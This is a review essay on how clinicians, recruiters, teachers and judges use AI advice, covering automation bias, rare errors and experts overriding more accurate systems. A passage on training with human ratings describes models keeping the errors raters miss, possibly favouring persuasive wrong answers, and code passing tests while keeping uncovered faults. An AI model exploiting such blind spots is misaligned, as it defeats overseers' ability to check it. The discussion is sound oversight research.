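Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 points above those working alone and 7.2 above those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. The table gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with no explanation. At least 5 of the 7.2 points came from cases where the AI was right, because it was right more often in this format and radiologists accepted its correct answers more often. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the AI was right, but it disappeared when the researchers analyzed only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

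Each format's benefit to overall accuracy was similar for radiologists with more and less than 12 years in the field, and for generalists and subspecialists. The experiment did not report how often each of these groups followed wrong advice. The comparison of formats also rests on only four to seven wrong answers per format. Still, the gap between the list and the other formats is larger than the 26-point gap between the least and most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

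### Automation bias or bad information

Training people to use AI might protect them from wrong advice where medical experience does not. In a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. The physicians could choose to consult an AI's suggestions. For half of the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors.

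In one of these cases, Bihorac describes a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that grew worse through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals between nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and cited results from a muscle test that was not in the case file. A physician could catch this error by knowing what the antibodies mean. They could also catch it by noticing that the test results did not exist, which takes hardly any medical knowledge.

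Physicians who had access to the flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, and those with accurate suggestions averaged 84.9%. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial's preprint, reports a standard deviation of 30.5 points for the group with flawed suggestions and 19.7 for the other group, so the errors may have ruined some answers and barely affected others. All the physicians took the 20-hour training course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, only that it did not make them immune to the errors.

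Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that this may be the ordinary effect of bad information rather than automation bias. People reason worse from false information whoever supplies it, and the trial had no group that received the same errors from a colleague. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

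That result supports the objection, although the two explanations can overlap. In the myasthenia case, the evidence against the AI's answer was on the screen, so physicians who followed it may still have shown automation bias. But the average scores do not show whether physicians overlooked the antibodies or noticed them and trusted the AI anyway. If wrong advice is equally harmful from any source, warning physicians about AI in particular will help less than getting them to check the facts behind an answer, such as whether a test was done.

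Like the mammogram experiment, the trial had no group working without AI, so it only compares bad advice with good. Bihorac describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) that first measured clinicians' accuracy without AI. The 457 clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure, and their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below its unaided level when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used recovered little of the loss. So wrong advice can make clinicians less accurate than they would be with no advice.

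### Mixed results across studies

Other research on experience is less consistent than the mammogram and aneurysm studies. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI. Two found that experts followed incorrect advice less often than non-experts. Four found that experts agreed with AI less often overall, and seven found no clear relationship between expertise and agreement. AI assistance improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six and experts more in two.

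Most of these results provide little evidence about whether experts can tell good advice from bad, since experts who agree with an AI less often may be rejecting both. Experts may also gain less from an AI because they make fewer mistakes for it to correct. Only the two studies of incorrect advice provide direct evidence about whether experts resist it better.

Studies also differ in whom they count as experts. Some compared subspecialists with general physicians, while others compared senior doctors with trainees. Knowledge of the particular subject may matter separately from seniority. Among the physicians and medical students in the skin study, those with more expertise in skin disease were less deferential, after allowing for whether they were students or physicians. But even relevant expertise does not always change how people use an AI. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma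 diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found no relationship between how experienced 61 dermatologists said they were at examining skin under magnification and how much an AI's explanations improved their accuracy.

The results may also depend on which decision researchers measure. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* asked 20 residents to categorize breast images and then decide what to do for the patient. When the AI was wrong but the resident chose the right category, the resident still followed the AI's error in deciding on treatment or follow-up 19.4% of the time. Residents chose the wrong category but the right plan in 4.3% of evaluations. A study that measured only how well the residents read the images would have missed much of the AI's influence. More senior residents resisted that influence better, but the evidence for this is weak because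 the study had only 20 participants.

### Errors within an expert's reach

Researchers who plant an error have to know the right answer, and they usually want an error that a competent participant could notice. Qazi and colleagues intended trained doctors to be able to identify the errors in their trial, according to its registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (Lahore University of Management Sciences). The mammogram experiment likewise used cases that radiologists could often categorize correctly. Both experiments therefore measured how often participants who still had a knowledge advantage over the AI used it when the AI contradicted them. Neither tested experts who have lost that advantage, and an AI that outperforms its reviewers will also make errors they can't recognize.

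Using an AI's natural errors does not solve this problem if the experts could solve the cases on their own. Spitzer and colleagues left out cases that a panel of radiologists considered too difficult, and a standard textbook covered the knowledge needed for 80% of the cases they kept. GPT-4 was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those it assisted, so on average the radiologists were novices relative to it. But on many of the cases GPT-4 got wrong, the radiologists may have known enough to see why.

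The skin study comes closer to testing experts who have no advantage over the AI, because the physicians could seldom identify the conditions alone. It is also the least useful study for detecting whether the AI misled them, because they had few correct answers for wrong advice to change. A better test would use cases that experts usually get wrong and count how often they adopt the AI's particular mistake.

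## Why errors become harder to spot as AI accuracy rises

An AI's errors may become harder to catch as its accuracy rises, for four reasons. The remaining errors may be in cases that people also find hard. People may pay less attention when errors are rare. They may also explain away signs that the AI is wrong because it has a good record. Finally, training an AI on human approval may remove only the errors people notice.

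### Errors on questions that people also find hard

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) put 1,886 questions to GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, and to more than 420 people. The questions ranged from difficult science to spotting deception in conversations. On the 952 questions in the final comparison, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer 49.9% of the time. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. A simple rule that used each side's confidence to choose between the two answers was right 69.3% of the time, about four more questions than the AI got right alone.

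Shi and colleagues ran a larger study, with 3,957 items and 416 raters, on tasks that matter for supervising AI. Human and AI accuracy were closer in this study, at 62.5% for groups of three people and 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. The correction opportunity, the share of cases in which only the humans were right, was 12.7%.

Rearranging the published figures shows how well people did on the questions the AI got right and on those it got wrong.

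| | People's accuracy where the AI was right | People's accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, no assistance | about 60% | about 29% |
| Shi and colleagues, no assistance | about 76% | 36.7% |
| Shi and colleagues, with three suggested answers | about 84% | 20.6% |

Without assistance, people in both studies were about half as likely to be right on questions the AI got wrong. They hadn't seen the AI's answers, so it could not have misled them; the questions that were hard for the AI were also hard for people.

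The last row shows results for raters who saw the model's three best answers in random order, each with a short reason. With this help, they did better where the model was right and much worse where it was wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7%). The share of all items on which they could correct the model fell from 12.7% to about 7%. On a set of questions about lying AI systems, the model's top answer was sometimes wrong while another of its suggestions was right. Raters who picked one of the suggestions in these cases chose the right one only 11% of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not prove that the assistance caused these changes, but *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern. On video game defects that the AI misjudged, testers were right 32.2% of the time unaided and 20.3% with the AI's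 help.

People could still have corrected many of Sonnet's errors if there had been a way to tell when to trust the human answer. A selector that always chose the right answer when either side had it would have scored 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried several rules for choosing whose answer to use, across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. For each combination, they picked the rule that did best on the test questions, which biases the result in the rules' favor. Even so, the chosen rules scored an average of 0.3 percentage points below the better side alone. Confidence was too weak a guide to which answer was right. When one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet were picked at random, its stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

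The overlap in errors also varied by subject. In Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, people tended to notice manipulation familiar from everyday life, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats. People's knowledge gave them an advantage there, but the AI's confidence on these tasks was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so it could not be used to decide when to ask a person.

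The raters in both studies were online workers, not specialists. They knew little about the hardest science questions, and a chemist checking chemistry answers might catch many more errors. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their results show that an AI's errors can cluster on questions that are hard for ordinary people, but it is unclear how far this holds for experts.

Neither study followed a model through an upgrade, so they do not show whether upgrades remove the errors people can see faster than the others. Both studies set aside tasks on which AI was already very good, because there was too little left to correct. On one set of factual questions that Xu and colleagues dropped from the combined test, the AI got 98.3% right, so a checker would have to read about 60 answers to find one error.

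### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things seldom appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly with airport baggage and medical scans in mind. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

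*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing a target. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. Research on the effect consistently finds that rarity mainly changes the criterion, so people can still distinguish targets but want more evidence before reporting them. According to one leading account, they also give up searching sooner.

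Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of an American breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer. The service had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers than these six did. Rarity may not account for the whole gap, because a test session also differs from a working day in other ways, such as interruptions and the knowledge of being tested.

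Like someone screening images for cancer, an expert checking a very accurate AI for errors is looking for something rare. The comparison is plausible but indirect, because an AI's error is a mismatch between its answer and the facts rather than a thing in an image, and finding it may take reasoning more than looking.

Caruso and colleagues review experiments in which the effect was stronger, or appeared only, when people learned after each case whether they had been right. In a task of identifying abnormal blood cells, both novices and experts became more reluctant to report rare targets when they had feedback, and neither group did so reliably without it. This is probably because feedback teaches people how rare the targets are. Many people who check AI seldom find out whether they were right, which might protect them from the effect. But a developer's claim that a system is 99% accurate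 could lead them to expect few errors even without feedback.

In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people became more willing to report targets after short periods in which targets were common and they received feedback. The effect lasted into later periods when targets were rare. An organization could try the same remedy by planting known errors among an AI's answers. This would help checkers who have become too reluctant to object, but it would not help them catch errors they cannot recognize.

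### When an AI gets worse and few people notice

People can keep expecting an AI to be accurate after its accuracy has fallen. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) told 48 physicians that an AI for classifying heart sounds had been 96% accurate in testing. Each physician then classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers had set the AI's advice to be right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the fourth.

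The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the later blocks they did better than the AI but worse than physicians did before seeing its advice. When the advice was wrong every time, they still ended up agreeing with it on about four recordings in ten.

Afterwards, only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes. Yet they could have noticed the decline without knowing the right answers, by counting how often they disagreed with the AI. A physician who is right 80% of the time alone, with errors independent of the AI's, would have disagreed with it on about 26% of recordings in the first block and 80% in the last.

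Half of the physicians classified each recording before they saw the AI's advice. This didn't help, and in the last block they did worse (52%) than those who saw the advice first (65%). The accuracy of their first answers stayed about the same throughout, but their confidence in those answers dropped as the AI got worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians took their growing disagreement with the AI as a sign that they were at fault.

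In this experiment the AI's errors became more common, not rarer, so it tests whether people notice when an AI they expect to be good fails. It is also a demanding test, because 18 of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students and only 11% of the whole group specialized in cardiology. In the last block the researchers paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, but this may have confused people as much as it warned them.

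### How a good record changes what evidence means

To some extent, people should discount evidence against an AI with a good record. Suppose an expert notices something odd about an answer, and that an oddity of this kind is *L* times as likely when the AI is wrong as when it is right. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, then

P(AI wrong, given the oddity) = *L*(1 − *a*) / [*L*(1 − *a*) + *a*].

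An expert might notice an oddity in an AI's answer that is 20 times as likely to appear in a wrong answer as in a right one. If the AI is right 75% of the time, there is an 87% chance that this answer is wrong. At 95% accuracy the chance is 51%, and at 99% it is 17%. The expert's knowledge and the oddity are the same in each case, but at 99% accuracy the oddity alone no longer justifies overriding the AI. It still justifies a closer look, because 17% is far above the AI's usual error rate of 1%. The danger is that people will ignore the oddity, or judge the answer by the AI's overall accuracy when the AI does badly on that kind of case.

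People may also defer to an AI even when they can see the right answer for themselves. In Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 1,339 Greek teachers each reviewed a student's exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. They had a list of which of the student's five answers were correct, so working out the proper grade took only simple arithmetic. The work deserved either an 8 or a 2, depending on the teacher, so the existing grade was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed that grade to a colleague or an AI.

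When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.4 points away from the fair grade, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label widened the gap by 22% after adjusting statistically for differences between teachers. The raw averages differ by about 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

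The harsh grade was three points below the fair grade. Even teachers correcting a colleague rather than an AI removed only about half of that error, although they had the answer in front of them.

It is unclear why the label mattered only for harsh grades. Megalokonomou suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people read strictness as competence, and the paper's statistical analysis attributes most of the effect to teachers rating the AI's ability more highly. But the paper also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than a colleague's, for both harsh and lenient grades. The teachers saw no record of the AI's past accuracy, so the experiment tests how the word "AI" affects people's judgement, and a long run of correct answers may affect it differently.

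Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians a chance to learn from experience that an AI was wrong. In two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, each participant saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient recovered. In both experiments, the labels were unrelated to the drug's actual effect. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug was useless.

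| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness (0–100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' choices made the error harder to discover. In the first experiment they treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive. With only about three such patients left untreated, they had little idea how many would have recovered without the drug. They also saw more of these patients recover after treatment simply because they treated more of them. An AI's advice can therefore shape the evidence that people later use to judge it, and people who nearly always follow good advice will rarely see what happens when they don't.

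These results don't show that the AI's credibility was the cause. The experiments had no group that received the same labels from another source, and an earlier experiment by the same researchers found a similar pattern among ordinary internet users who weren't told the labels came from an AI. In the first experiment, physicians' beliefs about the AI's reliability did not predict how they treated patients. Because the disease was invented, their medical knowledge gave them no advantage. Vinas and colleagues accept that following a classification may be reasonable when someone knows nothing else about a disease, but it is harder to defend after that person has seen 60 outcomes.

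Some evidence points the other way. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI with those who followed another person. When the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that reading came from the AI. But the AI raised more false alarms than human readers did, and final accuracy was lower with it (80.8% against 85.0%). Second readers may have been better at correcting the AI because they knew its alarms were often false. If so, a more accurate AI would reduce the suspicion that helped them catch its errors.

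### Training on human approval

When developers train a language model on people's ratings of its answers, they usually train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the first model so that its answers score well on that prediction.

When a model is trained on human ratings, the errors people can see might disappear first. Imagine a model that makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, of which raters notice 80 and miss 20. If training removes nine in ten of the errors they notice and none of the others, 28 errors remain and accuracy rises from 90% to 97.2%. But raters notice only 8 of those 28, so the share of errors they catch falls from 80% to 29%, even though their skill hasn't changed and the model isn't trying to deceive them.

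In this example, training does no harm. The raters miss 20 errors both before and after it, and everyone is better off with the improved model. But the same raters are now less useful as a check on the model. A more worrying possibility is that training favours persuasive wrong answers over correct ones, in which case the raters would miss more than 20 errors after it.

Shi and colleagues raise this concern, and one of their results shows how the problem could arise. Raters judging whether an AI agent's detailed plans were safe recognized 89.7% of the unsafe plans when working alone, but 81.2% when given the three suggested answers. The share of unsafe plans they missed therefore rose from about one in ten to nearly one in five. A developer who used the assisted judgements as a training signal would reward more unsafe plans than one who used the unassisted judgements. But Shi and colleagues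 did not train a model on the judgements, so their study does not show that the resulting errors would be harder to spot.

The same filtering happens with any way of grading answers. An AI trained to write code that passes automated tests will tend to keep the faults that the tests don't cover. Human approval is a special case because the people who later check the output may have the same blind spots as the people who rated answers during training. Expert raters would notice more errors than lay raters, but experts with a similar background would then have to find the errors those raters had missed.

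### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

One experiment comes close to directly testing what happens when an AI improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a job that required mathematics. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew their mathematical ability. Some recruiters worked alone, and others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. They knew what accuracy to expect and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for good decisions.

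Recruiters with higher-quality AI were less accurate than those with lower-quality AI, who spent more time on each application and were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. The difference came from the more experienced recruiters, who improved on the lower-quality AI's advice but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when using the higher-quality AI.

Dell'Acqua explains the drop in effort with a mathematical model. A recruiter can follow the AI without effort or spend effort *C* to examine the application properly. The recruiter uses the AI's signal to estimate the probability that the candidate is good, and examining the application is worthwhile only if that probability lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. A more precise AI pushes more of these probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the recruiter examines fewer applications. The combined accuracy of recruiter and AI is perfect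 when the AI is useless, because the recruiter then examines every application, and when the AI never errs, but it is lower in between.

The model assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort always finds the right answer, which is true only of an expert who can recognize every error the AI makes. This assumption maximizes the harm from inattention. A relative novice loses less by not looking, because they would have caught fewer of the errors. Attention and knowledge can therefore fail at different stages. Inattention does the most damage while experts can still recognize most of an AI's errors, and making experts more attentive brings little benefit once they can recognize only a few.

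The experiment cannot show where one stage ends and the other begins. The 75% and 85% figures came from programs that software engineers had written for an earlier study, and Dell'Acqua did not choose them to fall on either side of the recruiters' own accuracy. No experiment seems to have raised an AI's accuracy from below to above that of the same experts while recording which of its errors they caught. The claim that experts become worse at spotting errors as an AI overtakes them is therefore inferred from related evidence, much of it about lay raters, rare objects in images and advice that researchers had made wrong on purpose.

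## What happens when experts overrule a more accurate system

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 ear, nose and throat doctors diagnose 100 photographs of eardrums, choosing between a chronic infection with a hole in the eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, and neither. The doctors first worked alone, then repeated the task three months later with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. The AI diagnosed 95 of the photographs correctly, far more than any group of doctors managed without it.

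| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| First diagnosis differed from the AI's | 76 | 187 | 236 |
| Then accepted the AI's answer | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Right when they rejected it | 11 of 26 | 14 of 30 | 8 of 48 |
| Accuracy with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |

The doctors' first diagnosis conflicted with the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They rejected the AI's answer in 104 of these conflicts and were right in 33 of those 104 (32%).

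The doctors were fairly good at choosing when to reject the AI. The published counts imply that their first diagnosis was right in only 41 to 46 of the 499 conflicts. They kept about 70% of those right diagnoses and only about 13% of the wrong ones. But because they started with about ten times as many wrong diagnoses as right ones, the AI was still right in 64 to 69 of the 104 cases where they rejected it, about twice as often as the doctors.

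The professors accepted the AI's answer less often than the residents did, and ended up less accurate than the senior residents. Rejecting the AI lost them only two to four correct answers, because the AI was right in 13 to 15 of the 26 cases where they rejected it. They lost more through inconsistency. In 12 to 14 readings, a professor first gave the same correct diagnosis as the AI, then chose a different one three months later with the AI's correct answer on the screen. Doctors switched in this way 33 times across all 13 participants. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the normal variation in how a doctor reads the same image twice. So a doctor with the final say can replace an AI's correct answer with a wrong one without consistently disagreeing with it.

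Only three professors took part, so the differences between the groups are uncertain. The doctors saw no explanation or confidence level from the AI, and spent a median of three seconds on each photograph. Two otologists set the correct answers, and the study left out photographs they disagreed on. That may have removed some of the cases where a professor's objection would have been most useful.

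Endoscopists using a more accurate AI also did worse than the AI alone in a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed how 22 endoscopists judged videos of the condition with and without AI. Across 1,034 decisions, the AI was right 85% of the time. The endoscopists were right 69% of the time without it and 74% with it.

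The endoscopists disregarded correct AI advice in 165 decisions (16%). In 154 of these, they had also been wrong without the AI, so they seldom abandoned a right answer. They went against wrong advice and were right in 55 decisions. In the 220 decisions where exactly one of the two was right, the endoscopist was right only a quarter of the time.

The four experts in the group rejected more of the AI's correct advice than the other 18 endoscopists did, and were no better at resisting its wrong advice. When they had been wrong without the AI and its advice was correct, the experts switched to the right answer 28% of the time and the others 38%. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, both groups kept their answer a little over 70% of the time. However, four people are too few to represent experts in general.

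If the endoscopists had always followed the AI, 110 more decisions would have been correct, an improvement of about 11 percentage points. Roser and colleagues suggest that about 16% more of the decisions would have been correct, but this overstates the gain because it ignores the 55 decisions in which an endoscopist was right and the AI was wrong.

### Why experts keep their own answer

Experts can override a better AI because they are too sure of themselves, because they give its advice too little weight, or both. On a yes-or-no question, suppose the expert is confident in their own answer with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and the two rely on independent evidence. After a disagreement, the expert will judge the odds of being right as

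*p*/(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *a*)/*a*]^*w*,

where *w* is the weight the expert gives the AI's evidence. A weight of 1 is correct, and a weight of 0 ignores the AI.

Suppose an expert who is right 80% of the time on a certain kind of case disagrees with an AI that is right 95% of the time. An expert who knows both figures and gives the AI full weight will put the chance that their own answer is right at 17%, and will defer. An expert who feels 97% sure instead of 80% will put that chance at 63% and override the AI. So will an expert who is 80% sure but gives the AI's evidence only a quarter of its proper weight, because they will put the chance at 66%. An observer can't tell from the override alone which mistake the expert made. Feedback on their own errors would help an overconfident expert, while a record of the AI's accuracy would help one who underrates it.

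The Barrett's study contains some evidence of overconfidence. The experts reported more confidence than the other endoscopists, but without AI they were right only 71% of the time, compared with 68% for the others. In later interviews, endoscopists often could not give a specific reason for disregarding the AI and said it "did not feel right".

Roser and colleagues attribute many of the rejections to algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust advice from an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. But some experts may be reluctant to take anyone's advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people generally gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. National security professionals who made forecasts as part of their work gave little weight to advice from either source, and were less accurate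 than lay people as a result. If the same is true of doctors, making the AI seem less alien will not be enough to change their minds.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions. This was because they gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own evidence. The second mistake is the double-counting of shared evidence described earlier. It can make radiologists too sure of an answer when the AI agrees with them, and too reluctant to give way when it doesn't.

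Accountability may also matter, but neither the eardrum study nor the Barrett's study can show how much, because no patient's care depended on the answers. A doctor who may have to answer for a decision has a reason to want to understand and agree with it, but a doctor who worries about having to justify an override has a reason to follow the AI. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association wants laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient. Such a law would make following the AI safer for physicians, but its effect on accuracy would depend on whether the AI was right in the cases where they stopped overriding it.

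### Judges whose overrides helped

Average results can hide people who override an algorithm well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

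The successful judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but it fits the idea that the judges' advantage came from having information the algorithm didn't.

Finding such people is difficult because it takes a long record of their overrides and the outcomes. In bail cases the record is also incomplete. If a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. Angelova and colleagues had to develop new statistical methods to deal with this. Doctors face a similar problem when they dismiss an AI's warning and the patient never has the test that would show whether it was correct.

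### What the combined evidence shows

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) conducted the analysis of 106 experiments mentioned near the start. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (how much individual scores vary). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives the main results.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Human and AI together against human alone | +0.64 |
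| Together against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Together against the human, when the human was better | +0.46 |
| Together against the AI, when the AI was better | −0.54 |

People working with AI did better than people alone when the person was better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely reason is that the person usually makes the final decision. Someone who is better than the AI can pick out the useful parts of its advice, but someone who is worse has to judge a system that is right more often than they are.

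A person's judgement can still be useful when it is less accurate than the AI's. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that researchers have often found gains when they statistically combine separate human and AI judgements. The losses arise when people interact with the AI and have to decide how much to rely on it.

The averages also cover very different experiments. About 98% of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), people and AI together tended to lose accuracy when they made decisions and to gain when they created content. The experiments published in 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall gain or loss. Most of the experiments used simpler systems than today's language models.

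A newer analysis by the same research team, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), suggests that better AI has not solved the problem. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53, but fell short of either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The earlier analysis found a shortfall of 0.23, but the gap may not have grown, because the margin of error for the new figure runs from 0.18 to 0.52.

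Of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* that compare people using AI with people alone, only 171 also include the AI working alone. The rest, more than nine in ten, can't show whether the person improved on the AI's performance or made it worse.

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites an analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health care studies. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians and AI together outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

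### A trial that nearly closed the gap

An earlier trial found an especially large gap between doctors using AI and AI alone. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave physicians written cases and scored their diagnostic reasoning. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases and scoring method to test a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. In this trial of 70 physicians, described earlier, it made little difference whether the doctor or the AI gave an opinion first. Either way, the AI then set out where the two agreed and disagreed and listed the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The physicians could question it before submitting a final answer.

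Physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources such as medical databases, 82% with AI when they answered before seeing its opinion, and 85% with AI when they saw its opinion first. The AI alone averaged 87%. The gap between physicians with AI and AI alone was two to five points, down from about 16 in the earlier trial. Since GPT-4 alone did about as well in both trials, Everett and colleagues credit the new design for the improvement. But the physicians were also more familiar with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

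The difference between physicians with AI and AI alone was small enough to be due to chance, but this does not show that they performed equally well. Everett and colleagues scored only 30 answers from the AI alone, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of about ten points between the two ways of working. The trial could easily have missed a loss of a few points.

When physicians answered first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. But the AI's opinion was not always independent of theirs. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician went first, but in only 3% when the AI did. Everett and colleagues conclude that the physician's answer could influence the AI even when the AI had instructions to ignore it. If the AI drifts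 towards the doctor's view, the doctor can lose the benefit of its accuracy and miss a disagreement that might have led them to reconsider.

### The argument for leaving doctors out

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla on whether autonomous AI will provide better care than physicians who use AI. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their argument. They say AI already outperforms physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. They argue that once AI is consistently better than people at a task, people who try to correct it are likely to make its results worse.

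They base this second claim on the analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. They expect algorithm aversion to cause harmful overrides, especially by highly trained experts, and expect physicians to become less skilled as they rely on AI. They also point to chess, where computers working alone had surpassed even the best teams of people and computers by 2017. They predict that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" tasks in medicine by 2030.

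Two of the four have a financial interest in the subject. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai Health and OpenAI, among other AI ventures. Some of the studies the four cite also come from companies testing their own AI, including Google and Microsoft.

The eardrum and Barrett's results support the claim that human correction can worsen the results of a more accurate AI. Most of the essay's comparisons between AI and doctors do not test that claim, because they measure each working alone. Chess is also an imperfect comparison, because every fact about a position is on the board, while a doctor may know something about a patient that nobody has given the AI.

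### Do the results apply to real patients?

One of the essay's main examples is Google's medical AI, AMIE, which interviewed actors playing patients. Physicians who reviewed 159 simulated consultations rated AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaints 97% of the time, compared with 50% for physicians. Robert Wachter, a physician who has written about AI in medicine, accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when somebody has already selected the relevant facts, and that doctors may then hinder it. But he objects that real patients often don't know which facts matter. He cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when lay people described a case to it than when it received the written case.

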